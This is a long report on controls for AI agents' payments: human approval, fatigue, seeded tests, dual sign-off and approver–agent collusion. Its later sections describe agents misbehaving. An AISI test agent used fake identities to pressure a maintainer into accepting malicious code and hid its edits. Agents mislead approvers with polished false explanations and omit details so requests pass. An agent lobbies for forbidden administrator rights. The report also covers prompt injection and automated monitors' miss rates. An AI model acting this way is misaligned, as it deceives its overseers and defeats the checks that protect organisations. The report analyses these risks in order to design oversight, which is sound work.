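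That trade-off looks attractive in theory, but nobody has shown that a filter for payments would work as well. A thief can also study what the filter lets through, and no person would see those requests. The largest payments and changes of bank details should therefore go to an approver whatever the filter decides. Another risk is automation bias, in which an approver who knows that software has already checked a request may check it less carefully. Many of the participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues did this when the agent's code passed its checks. Combining a filter with an approver adds less protection if both miss the same requests, and the same is true of adding a second signature.

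Outside organisations have tested Anthropic's automated reviewer. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The reviewer's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack Claude with hostile text, and none succeeded with the reviewer on. This is only weak evidence that the reviewer helps, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded just 0.09% of the time on average even without it.

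### Approving plans

A person can approve an agent's plan once, before work starts, instead of approving each step. The Singapore Consensus lists this among the alternatives to approving every action. Plan approval requires only one decision, while the user is still thinking about the task. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people do read plans.

The danger is that the agent may not carry out the plan correctly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports related problems with Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that let users edit its plan and required them to approve irreversible actions.

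In their first study, twelve employees of a large technology firm gave the agent three tasks. One was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and the person and agent together got this wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. In another task, the agent reported adding three items to a food order when only two were in the basket, and the user believed it.

A later study by the same researchers asked people to judge whether the agent's finished answers were right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with twelve people, it helped them find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than users of the old display.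 These studies are small, but they give reason not to judge an approval screen by how quickly or confidently people use it.

For payments, the company can avoid much of this problem by describing each one in the plan as exactly as it would in a separate approval request. Software can then stop any payment that differs from its line in the plan.

### Batches, and the Citigroup trade

Batching puts several actions into one approval request. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) studied how often an agent should stop for confirmation during a long task. If users confirm only at the end, they may have to search the whole history for an error and redo the work. If they confirm every step, they might as well do the task themselves. The best interval depends on how long checks and repairs take and how accurate the agent is. This reasoning applies to work that can be redone. A payment may be impossible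 to reverse, so a batch that includes one has to be checked before it runs.

A trade at Citigroup shows how a batch of warnings can fail. On 2 May 2022, a trader at its London broker intended to sell $58 million of shares but typed the value into the field for the number of units, creating a $444 billion order across 349 stocks. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, a pop-up then listed 711 warning messages, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that traders were allowed to override.

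The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* adds that 65 of the 711 alerts were hard blocks, which no trader could override and which stopped $248 billion of the order. A second pop-up then showed the total value of what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Later controls stopped most of the rest, but the firm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, 14 minutes after placing it. Citigroup lost $48 million.

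The trader who made the original mistake also dismissed the warnings, so this wasn't independent approval. It is still useful evidence about confirmation screens. Hiding the important warnings among hundreds of others was clearly poor design, but that doesn't explain why the trader accepted the second pop-up, which showed a total more than 3,000 times the intended one. Adding another confirmation to a weak one may achieve little.

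A fixed limit on the total value of an order would have stopped the trade without relying on anyone's attention. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, but its London desk had none. A company that batches its agent's payments should likewise set a maximum total that the approver can't override, and list unusual payments first.

### Limiting the approver's workload

If attention falls as requests accumulate, a company can cap how many requests one person reviews in a day. None of these studies tested such a cap, so the right number is a guess. Anthropic's figures suggest that attention is a problem by 50 prompts, though its testers were answering quick prompts about code, not spending eight minutes on each. For the invented agent, two approvers with 25 requests each would take the same total review time as one with 50.

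Changing the order of the requests costs nothing. If the catch rate really fell from 17% to 5% during the day, reviewing a $200,000 change of bank details in the morning would prevent an expected loss of $170, compared with $50 if it were reviewed last. Urgent requests may not be able to wait until morning, but a fresh reviewer could take them.

Requests above the cap should wait or go to another qualified approver, as unanswered ones do. The Singapore Consensus reports that Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to cause approval fatigue on purpose. A thief who controlled the hypothetical agent could send a hundred harmless requests and then a fraudulent one. A sudden rise in requests should therefore prompt an investigation, even if each request looks fine.

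Slowing the approver down, for example by disabling the "approve" button for ten seconds, is another common idea, but the evidence for it is poor. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and other researchers tried to reduce misses of rare targets. One was to force people to respond more slowly, which didn't help. A delay gives approvers time to look at the request, but they may look at something else instead.

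Assigning approvals to people who understand the subject looks more promising. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These figures are rough because only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which suggests that companies should choose approvers for their knowledge of the subject rather than their experience with the tool.

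### Testing approvers with fake requests

Seeded test requests are harmless fakes, built to deserve refusal, that a company mixes in with real requests to measure the catch rate.

Airports have long used a system that projects images of guns and explosives into X-rays of passengers' bags (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). Screeners learn straight away when they have spotted a fake, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training.

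The number of tests needed depends on how precise the estimate has to be. With *n* tests and a true catch rate of *d*, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*d* × (1 − *d*) ÷ *n*).

The margin is widest when *d* is 50%, and even then about 96 tests are enough to estimate the catch rate to within 10 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many tests. At two tests a day, the invented agent's approver would complete 96 in under ten weeks, and the reviews would cost $768.

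A company can detect a serious problem with 20 tests. An approver who catches 60% of bad requests would refuse at least 8 of the 20 about 98% of the time, while one who catches 17% would do so only about 1% of the time. Measuring fatigue takes longer because the company needs separate estimates for the start and end of the day.

Tests might also improve the approver's attention. Two tests a day would raise the share of requests that deserve refusal from 0.5% to about 4%. Becker and colleagues had students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the real searches. The students found more of the Ts in the real searches when 50 test searches were scattered among 250 real ones and they were told each time where the test T was. In a later experiment with two possible targets, tests raised the detection rate from 68% to 76%. The gain seemed to come from making targets feel more common,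 not from the feedback alone.

The benefit didn't spread to other kinds of target. When every test used the same one of two target letters, people got better at finding that letter but not the other. Tests built only from duplicate invoices would probably do little to help an approver notice a forged bank account. The company needs to vary the tests and update them as new frauds appear.

The case for using seeded tests to measure the catch rate is much stronger than the case for using them to raise it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of the seven remedies worked, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and that it also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues found no such increase. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test images did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

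The payment process must recognise a fake request and refuse to pay it even if the approver accepts it, and nothing on the approver's screen should reveal that it is fake. Obvious fakes will also inflate the score. Approvers should know that tests exist, but not when they will appear. If someone accepts a test, the company should tell them soon afterwards so they can learn from it. A low score is a reason to check the workload and the screen first, and the score alone can't show whether an approver is tired or dishonest.

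### Who takes the blame

Critics object that human approval can hold people responsible for decisions they had little power over. If a fraudulent payment goes through, the log shows who approved it, but the company may have given that person 300 requests, a few seconds for each, and a screen that left out the account number. *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive at the network equipment company Extreme Networks, argues that reviewing every action doesn't automatically create accountability and that approval can become a ritual. His company sells automation, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

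Experiments offer limited support for the idea that people take more care when their name is on the decision, though it may be true of an accountant with a professional reputation. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated and still accepted 86% of the dangerous commands. Becker and colleagues cite a study in which filming people improved their detection overall but didn't reduce the extra misses that occurred when targets were rare.

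Investigators can look beyond the person who clicked to the firm's controls. After the Citigroup trade, the FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, fined it £33.9 million. The FCA criticised Citigroup for a badly designed pop-up that traders could dismiss without reading, for having no limit on an order's total value and for poor monitoring, although the headline of a law firm's summary, Foot Anstey's *Enforcement Watch*, attributes the fine to human error. A company that relies on a tired approver to catch its agent's mistakes could face similar criticism.

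That doesn't stop the employer from disciplining or dismissing the approver. To make the responsibility fair, the company has to give approvers enough time, the evidence they need and the right to refuse a request or pass it to someone else without penalty. It should also record the conditions of each approval, such as how many requests the person had already reviewed that day and how long this one was open. An investigator could then see that the approver accepted the fraudulent payment after reviewing 140 other requests that day, and ask who had set that workload.

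## Dual sign-off

Dual sign-off requires two authorised people to each accept an action before it runs. The second approver may catch a mistake that a tired first approver missed, such as a fraudulent payment, and one dishonest person cannot release money alone. But a second review takes as much work as the first and usually catches fewer errors, because the first approver has already removed some and the two people tend to overlook the same ones.

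### Four forms

| Form | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Preparer and checker | One person prepares the payment and another accepts it | Only one person sees it with fresh eyes |
| In sequence | Two approvers review in turn, and the second can see that the first accepted | The second may rely on the first |
| Blind | Two approvers review separately, and neither sees the other's answer until both have decided | The same false evidence can fool both |
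| Any two of a group | Any two of, say, five authorised people accept | A thief can look for the two most lenient |

If an agent replaces the clerk who prepares a company's payments and the rules still require one human signature, only one person is left in the process, although the log still shows a maker and a checker. The company also loses a safeguard, since the clerk might have questioned why a supplier of office chairs was billing for legal advice. To keep two people involved, the company needs two human signatures on what the agent proposes.

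The person who instructs the agent shouldn't provide one of those signatures. An employee who tells the agent to pay an invoice and then approves the payment is approving their own request. Something similar may have happened in the Kiro outage, where engineers reportedly didn't need the second approval that AWS normally required.

Letting any two members of a group approve an action makes absences easier to cover, but it can let through more errors than a single approver would. Suppose the system sends all five members of a group a request to approve a wrong payment, and pays as soon as two accept. If each member misses 40% of errors independently, at least two will accept the payment 66% of the time, compared with 40% for a single approver. The system should therefore pick two members at random and stop the payment if either refuses.

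### What the second approver adds

Suppose each of two approvers misses a share *m* of wrong actions. If their misses are independent, meaning that an error that one misses is no more likely than other errors to get past the second, then a share *m*² gets past both. The invented agent's careful approver misses 40% of wrong actions, so 16% would get past two such people.

Misses are rarely independent. The correlation *r* measures how far they coincide, from 0 for independence to 1 when both approvers always miss the same errors. To derive the joint miss rate, give each approver a score of 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. Each score has an average of *m* and a variance of *m*(1 − *m*). The product of the two scores is 1 only when both approvers miss, so its average is the share that both miss. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which here is *r*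 times the variance. This gives

share both miss = *m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*).

With *m* at 40% and *r* at 0.5, 16% + 12% = 28% of errors get past both approvers. The table shows how quickly the benefit shrinks as *r* rises. The last column is the $8 cost of a review divided by the 0.5% error rate and by the extra share of errors caught.

| Correlation *r* | Both miss | Extra errors the second approver catches | A second review pays above |
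|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 24% | About $6,700 |
| 0.25 | 22% | 18% | About $8,900 |
| 0.5 | 28% | 12% | About $13,300 |
| 0.75 | 34% | 6% | About $26,700 |
| 1 | 40% | 0% | Never |

For a $20,000 payment, a second review prevents an expected loss of $24 if misses are independent and $12 if *r* is 0.5. After the $8 cost of the review, that leaves little to cover delays. For a $200,000 change of bank details, the expected loss prevented is $240 or $120, respectively. The hypothetical agent's owner could sensibly require two signatures on its five largest or most sensitive actions each day, at an extra cost of $40, and one signature on the other 45.

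For very large payments, even a tiny chance of error justifies the second review. *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win In $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (Hill, 2022) describes Citibank's attempt to recover $500 million that it had accidentally wired to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. In February 2021 a federal court in New York held that the lenders could keep the money as a valid, if unintentional, repayment of Revlon's debt. The money looked lost for 19 months, until an appeals court overturned that decision in September 2022. If *r* is 0.5 and the whole sum is at risk, a second review that costs $8 pays for itself on a $500 million payment once the chance of error exceeds about 1 in 7.5 million.

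The testers in Anthropic's study each refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. Two approvers this careless would together refuse about 25% if their misses were independent, which is less than half of what one careful approver catches.

The formula also holds only if people work as hard in a pair as they do alone. If both approvers relaxed until each missed 63% of errors, the pair would miss 40%, the same as one careful person. Even a conscientious second approver has a harder task when reviewing only what the first accepted, because the share of wrong requests falls from 0.5% to 0.2%, and people are worse at finding rarer problems. Adding a second approver also increases wrongful refusals. If each approver refuses 1% of sound requests and either can stop a payment, the pair will stop nearly 2% of sound requests.

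### Why two people make the same mistake

Approvers can miss the same errors without speaking to each other, because some errors are harder to spot. Suppose half of the agent's wrong payments are duplicate invoices, which each approver misses 10% of the time, and half rest on forged letters, which each misses 70% of the time. Each approver misses 40% overall. If their misses are independent within each type, both miss 1% of the duplicates and 49% of the forgeries. That averages 25%, compared with 16% if their misses were independent overall. The difference in difficulty alone produces a correlation of nearly 0.4 between their misses.

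Approvers' errors become even more correlated when they use the same screen. If it cuts off the account number, neither approver can check it. A summary written by the agent has a similar effect, since both approvers start from the same claim, such as "the supplier has confirmed its new bank details", which may be false. Shared training can also leave them with the same gaps, for instance if the company has taught its staff to look for duplicates but not forged letterheads.

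The approvers may also rely on each other. The first can assume that the second will catch anything serious, while the second assumes that the first has already looked. Psychologists call this drop in effort on a shared task social loafing. Hiding each approver's answer from the other keeps the second from relying on the first's approval, but both may still make less effort because they know somebody else is checking.

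Dual sign-off should catch more problems if the two approvers check different evidence. If a supplier writes to change its bank details, one approver could compare the letter with earlier correspondence while the other calls the phone number already on file. A forged letter might fool the first approver, but it wouldn't affect the phone call. Either approver should still be free to refuse the whole change.

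### Evidence from hospitals and laboratories

Much of the field evidence comes from hospitals, where two nurses often have to check a medicine before a patient receives it. Westbrook (2026) reports in *Outdated, overused and ineffective* that her team observed 298 nurses giving more than 5,100 doses in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required independent double checks on nearly 70% of the doses. Nurses checked independently in only 1% of those cases, and in 93% they shared information while checking. The team found no link between the required checks and fewer or less severe errors. When nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it, errors were somewhat less common, possibly because the nurses had a reason to look closely.

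The wider research on double-checking is limited. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review, found 13 studies, three of them of good quality. Only one of those three showed a significant link between double-checking and fewer errors, and none of the 13 examined whether it reduced harm to patients. An earlier review by Alsulami and others, covering work up to October 2010, found 16 articles, only three of them quantitative.

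Nurses rarely check independently on the ward, so Westbrook's team tested the method in a randomised simulation, reported in *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*. The team paired 82 nurses from two children's hospitals for two-hour sessions, with errors planted among the medicines. Each pair used both single checking and independent double checking, in random order. Nurses found 66.3% of the errors with single checking and 77.7% with independent double checking.

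If misses had been independent, two people who each catch 66.3% of errors would together have caught about 89%. The actual result implies a correlation of roughly 0.5 between the two checkers' misses, although this estimate doesn't separate shared blind spots from any loss of effort. The gain came entirely from experienced nurses, whose detection rate rose from 63.2% to 82.5%. Among nurses with under five years' experience, the rate fell from 73.0% to 67.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. These newer nurses found 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers, which suggests that they were relying on the second checker.

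In other simulations, nurses missed many errors despite double checks. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, compared pairs of nurses who used single or double checks. Of the 21 pairs who double-checked, 7 found the planted errors, compared with 2 of the 22 who single-checked. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have corrected at the double check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the nurses discussed the step that was wrong and passed it.

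Laboratory results are more encouraging when the checkers work separately. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched imitation mammograms for a letter E, which appeared in 10% of the images. Those who worked alone found 39.8% of the targets. Pairs who couldn't see each other's marks found 70.9% between them, more than the 64.9% expected from the solo rate if misses were independent. The people in pairs happened to do slightly better individually than those working alone, and the expected figure based on their own rates is about 73%, so their misses coincided only slightly more often than chance would produce. The pairs also made more false alarms, averaging 3.0 over the session compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

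In a second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors, but the pairs still found about 67% of the targets in the final stage. Blind checking therefore had no clear advantage in this task. Cymek also reviews earlier work on chemical production, in which people handling several jobs at once checked much less when they could see a reliable partner's answers. An accountant with a full inbox is probably closer to that situation than to the inspection task.

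A second person seems to help least when both people monitor a machine together. Cymek mentions two aviation studies in which two-person crews detected no more autopilot failures than individuals did. In a simulated chemical plant, two people sharing the job checked about as many of the machine's decisions as one person did alone.

None of these experiments used payments, so the percentages won't transfer, but they give a company little reason to assume that two signatures halve its losses. Westbrook concludes that hospitals should stop requiring double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. She cites a 2024 study of an American children's intensive care unit that dropped mandatory double checks for high-risk medicines, with no rise in errors or deaths over 40 months. Her argument is strong where the only danger is an honest mistake. A payments team also has to worry about theft,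 and an approver who wanted to steal would not ask for a second check. A compulsory second signature blocks that person unless the two signatories conspire, even if it catches few mistakes.

### Counting software as a signatory

An automated reviewer is cheap and doesn't get tired, so a company might let it provide one of the two signatures. In Anthropic's study, the reviewer allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and adding the human testers' decisions would have stopped only 6 of those. The testers refused 13.6% of all the commands, so they would have refused about 16 of the 116 if their decisions had been independent of the reviewer's. The difference is too large to be due to chance, so the commands the reviewer missed were probably harder for people to recognise as well.

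The reviewer alone caught 89%, and the reviewer and testers together caught 89.6%. Shared errors explain only a little of why the gain was so small, because even 16 refusals would have raised the total to just 90.5%. The testers added little mainly because they caught little overall. An approver who refused 60% of what the reviewer allowed would have raised the total to about 96%.

These calculations concern two separate judgments, since no tester knew what the software had decided. In practice, automation bias could lower the total. In *Lean back or lean in*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to find defects in images of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while others received boards that a robot appeared to have inspected first. The robot marked nearly 95% of the defects correctly but missed five near the end. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those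 five, and students working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups looked over almost all of each board and said they had tried hard, so a log of time spent on each request might not reveal the problem.

A company can reduce this effect by running the automated reviewer in the background and showing its verdict only after the person has decided. If the two disagree, a second person can decide. This takes little extra human time because most requests are sound and both reviewers will usually accept them.

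An automated reviewer shouldn't replace the second person for the largest actions. Anyone who controls its settings can make it approve a payment, so an insider who has that access and is also the human approver could release a payment alone. If the agent and the reviewer run on the same language model, they may also misread an invoice in the same way. An automated reviewer is more useful as a third check, or as a second check on mid-sized payments that would otherwise have only one.

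### Europe's two-person rule for biometric matches

Under Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, two competent people must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance from features such as their faces), so software can't provide either sign-off.

The word "separately" matters because these matches are especially likely to fool two people in the same way. A face recognition system picks out a suspect because two faces look alike, so a false match will often look convincing to anyone who compares the photographs. A second officer may add little by comparing the same photographs, and would add more by checking whether the person could have been there at the time. However, the Act doesn't require the two people to use different evidence.

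EU or national law can waive the rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a second verification can take too long, for example when someone is about to leave a railway station. But a false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so a waiver removes the second check in some of the cases where a mistake does the most harm.

### Delay, absence and emergencies

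Requiring a second signature has drawbacks beyond the time spent reviewing. Independent double checks in the nursing trial took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines. Westbrook adds that nurses lose time looking for a colleague, often interrupt that colleague's work, and may keep a patient waiting for pain relief. In one children's hospital, second checks took about 300 nursing hours a day. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main reasons nurses skip the check.

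Software can block a payment until a second person approves it, but the payment then has to wait until both approvers are available. If two named approvers are each away 10% of the time, at least one is missing 19% of the time. If any two people from a group of five can approve, fewer than two are available only about 0.05% of the time, provided their absences are unrelated. A public holiday would break that assumption, so some of the five should work in another office or country.

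Sending the request to both approvers at once shortens the wait and makes it easier to keep their answers hidden from each other. Approvals also have to last long enough for both to be valid when the action runs. If each lasts 15 minutes and the second approver is in an hour-long meeting, the first approval will expire before the payment can run. Letting the first approval last longer solves this, provided both approvals cover the same fingerprint of the request and the system rechecks the facts just before paying.

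Some actions can't wait for two people, so an emergency override lets one approver act alone and postpones the second review. That approver should have to give a reason, and the system should alert the other approvers immediately. The override should expire after one action. Someone who took no part in the decision should review it by the next working day.

Later review works well for actions the company can reverse, such as disconnecting a server during an attack, but it can't bring back a payment that has reached a thief. The company could limit the payments one person may release in an emergency to, say, $50,000 a day, and require two signatures for anything above that, whatever the reason.

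Overrides also weaken protection against fraud more than their frequency suggests. If approvers use the override for one request in ten and their misses are otherwise independent, the share of ordinary errors that gets through rises only from 16% to about 18%. But a thief who can make every fraudulent request look urgent always faces one approver instead of two, and gets through 40% of the time. The person who reviews an override should therefore find out who declared the emergency and whether it was real, even when the payment itself looks correct.

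## How collusion between an approver and an agent differs from ordinary fraud

Requiring two signatures protects a payment only if the signers don't collude. In ordinary collusive fraud, a clerk prepares a payment to a company that doesn't exist, a manager approves it, and they split the money. Each has a motive (such as debt), an opportunity that comes with the job, and a justification (perhaps that the firm underpays them). Each also depends on the other's silence, because either can confess.

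Unlike a clerk who commits fraud, an AI agent has no debts, takes no share of the proceeds and can't go to prison. Whether an approver can collude with it depends on what the approver knows and what the agent is doing. The log may not be enough to determine whether they colluded, because several situations leave the same entry, showing that an agent proposed a harmful action and an authorised person accepted it.

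### What fraud by several people costs

*Occupational Fraud 2026*, a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding the organisations they worked for. Two or more people took part in almost half of them.

| People involved | Share of cases | Median loss | Range of the middle half of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | $12,000 to $250,000 |
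| Two | 18% | $125,000 | $35,000 to $580,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | $65,000 to $1.6 million |

The ACFE suggests that losses grow partly because people who work together can get around controls that would stop one person acting alone. That is plausible, but the figures can't prove it, because large schemes may need more people and investigators see only discovered frauds.

Taking on a partner reduces a fraudster's share and adds the risk of betrayal. Two people who split $125,000 equally get $62,500 each, hardly more than the median for someone working alone. If each member of a scheme independently has a 20% chance of talking in any year, the chance that the scheme stays secret for the year is 80% for one person, 64% for two and 51% for three.

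Colleagues outside the scheme can also expose it. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds in ACFE's study, and more than half of those tips came from employees.

In collusive fraud, the partner is often a supplier, and using an agent changes that kind of fraud little. A supplier can still inflate its invoices and pay the approver to accept them, while the agent processes each one correctly. The median loss was $240,000 when suppliers took part.

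### Why pairs lie more than individuals

Working with a partner can make people more dishonest. Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, tested this with a dice game in Germany. One player rolled a die in private and reported a number. The second player saw the report, then rolled in private and also reported a number. If the two reports matched, each player earned that number in euros, and nothing otherwise.

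Honest pairs would report matches about 16.7% of the time. The actual pairs reported them 81.5% of the time, compared with 55% for people who played both parts alone. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* notes that another team repeated the main test and found a similar but smaller effect.

Like an approver, the second player sees a claim and decides whether it pays out. When second players earned a fixed €1 whatever they reported, matches fell to about 42%. That was still far above the honest rate, so some people lied purely to benefit their partner.

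Fixing the first player's pay instead reduced lying by about as much, although the second player could still profit from a match. If people lie partly out of loyalty to a partner who stands to gain, an approver might be less inclined to lie for an agent that gains nothing. But the experiment paired people only with other people, and some users may come to treat an agent as a colleague.

### Four cases behind the same log entry

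The cases differ in whether the approver knows that the action works against the organisation, and in whether the agent is doing what somebody in the organisation asked or has gone beyond it.

| | Approver doesn't know | Approver knows |
|---|---|---|
| Agent does what somebody in the organisation asked | Drift: both sides favour speed, and checks become lax | Tool use: a dishonest approver directs an obedient agent |
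| Agent goes beyond what anybody there asked | Manipulation: the agent misleads or presses an honest approver | Knowing help: the approver assists an aim the organisation didn't set |

Collusion requires knowing cooperation between the approver and the party whose action needs approval. By that standard only knowing help deserves the name.

When an approver uses the agent as a tool, the fraud is closer to forging a second signature than to collusion. One person has defeated a control designed for two, and calling it collusion would suggest that the agent had also made a choice. When the agent manipulates the approver, the approver is a victim. Drift involves neither agreement nor knowledge, so an approver who notices that the checks have become worthless and carries on for the bonus is no longer just drifting.

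Courts may well decide that even an approver who knowingly helps an agent isn't colluding with it, because an agent has no mind and so can't cooperate knowingly. For a company designing controls, it is more useful to ask whether the agent would keep pursuing the aim if this approver stopped helping. If it would try another approver or another route, dismissing the approver won't remove the danger, and the company has two parties to control. If the agent were only an obedient tool, it would do nothing more once the approver had gone.

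If a thief hijacks the agent and bribes the approver, the thief and the approver are colluding as in ordinary fraud, and the agent follows the thief's instructions.

### A dishonest approver with an obedient agent

Suppose an approver tells a payments agent to prepare a $20,000 payment to a company she secretly owns, and then approves it. If a clerk prepared the payment instead, she would have to deceive or recruit him, and he might refuse.

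*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people and machines refuse dishonest instructions. In one game, participants wrote instructions for reporting die rolls, and higher reports earned more money. When asked to cheat as much as possible, three of the four language models complied 98% of the time and the fourth 79%. In a second game, which involved declaring income for tax, models complied with roughly 60% of fully dishonest instructions. Across the two games, people followed only about 25 to 40% of such instructions, even though refusing cost them money.

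The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. An explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions reduced compliance more than general reminders about honesty did. But a model can refuse a dishonest instruction on those grounds only if it can recognise the dishonesty. The models in the dice game were openly told to lie, whereas an instruction to pay a supplier looks the same whether or not the approver owns the supplier.

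The form of the instructions also affected honesty. When participants reported their own rolls, 95% were honest. About 75% were honest when they wrote a rule telling a machine what to report for each number, and about 15% chose full honesty when they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

The dial in the dice game let people profit from a lie without explicitly asking for one. An approver who tells an agent to clear every invoice by Friday can similarly deny having asked it to skip a check. The game paid only a few cents a roll, so we can't infer much from the percentages about how many employees would steal.

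In the dice game, Köbis and colleagues found no sign that people writing in plain language asked machines to cheat more than they asked other people. In the tax game, the difference was small. Agents may therefore not make many more approvers dishonest, but they may make it much easier for each dishonest approver to find a helper.

### An agent that misleads or presses an honest approver

OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, includes exploiting people's trust among its ten main risks for agents. It describes confident, polished explanations that led operators to approve harmful actions. An agent can mislead operators this way because of prompt injection, or because a false explanation helps it finish its task.

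Language models can be very persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments in which 6,923 people discussed British policy questions by text with an AI model or a human persuader (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, preprint, June 2026, since revised). Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. The AI models moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

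In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to a canvasser from a professional fundraising firm. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the model raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to messages of about 50 words, sent at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false.

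Approving a payment differs from the study's task because the participants had no invoice to compare with the claims, and most policy questions have no correct answer. They also talked for a median of 14 minutes, which few approvers would spend on a routine request. The result is most relevant to approval systems that let the agent argue its case at length. Most of the change in opinion had faded when the researchers contacted participants five to ten months later, but a thief needs the approver to stay convinced only until the payment goes through.

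In its *Incident Report* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes an agent pressuring a real approver. In July 2026, during a test of how well models solve cybersecurity problems, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It created several false identities and used them to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, into approving the code. The maintainer refused. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

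Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI concludes that it did so in pursuit of its assigned task. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty description made it seem impossible within the rules. AISI found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

These numbers don't measure how often agents would behave this way at work, because AISI deliberately gave the tested agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI also can't yet tell how far the agent treated the situation as fictional. It found no resulting harm, but says that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on people's vigilance.

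An agent can use false identities to undermine dual sign-off. An approver who hesitates will often ask whether anyone else has looked at the request, and the agent can answer through invented colleagues. Five accounts controlled by one agent don't provide a second check, even if their messages look different.

### Drift without an agreement

Suppose a company pays its approver a bonus for clearing requests quickly and adjusts its AI agent to produce more requests that pass. The agent might begin to leave out details that used to prompt questions, such as a mismatch with the purchase order. The approver then finds requests easier to accept and spends less time on each. The faster approvals reinforce the shorter requests, although neither the approver nor the agent has proposed anything to the other.

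The approver reviews 50 requests a day, and on average one request every four days is wrong. If the time per review fell from eight minutes to two, and the catch rate fell from 60% to 20%, the change would be hard to see in the company's figures.

| | Careful review | After drift |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing each day | 6.7 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Wrong actions accepted in 22 working days | 2.2 | 4.4 |

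The company saves five hours every day, but there are about two more wrong actions a month, and these may take weeks to discover.

Experiments with pairs offer indirect evidence that people can coordinate without discussing it. In one of Weisel and Shalvi's pairs, both players had been reporting fours until the second player answered a four with a six, apparently to suggest moving to a higher number. *Collaborative Dishonesty with Unequal Profits* (2023) found that players learned to use their reports as covert signals, and that dishonest cooperation continued even when one partner gained more.

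The players in those experiments knew they were lying, so the results show how easily people reach a silent understanding but not how often honest approvers drift. Approvers can also become lax from tiredness, even when they aren't rewarded for speed. Drift differs from fatigue because the rewards keep pushing approvers in the same direction after they have rested.

### Knowing help for an agent's own aim

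Suppose an agent that reconciles accounts keeps requesting administrator rights. The approver knows the work doesn't need them and that company policy forbids granting them. But the agent has made her team's results look good, and it argues that it could do more with wider access. She grants the rights and records a false reason.

The approver wasn't deceived about what she was approving, so she isn't a victim of manipulation, even if the agent talked her into it. People who join a human fraud have often been talked into it too, and that doesn't make them innocent. She wasn't just exploiting software either, even if she wanted better results, because the request for wider access didn't come from her.

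An agent's access determines what it can offer an approver. An agent that only drafts reports can offer its work, praise or a persuasive argument. One that reads confidential files could offer information, and one that makes payments could offer the company's money. An approver might also help without reward, because she believes the agent's aim is good or feels sorry for it.

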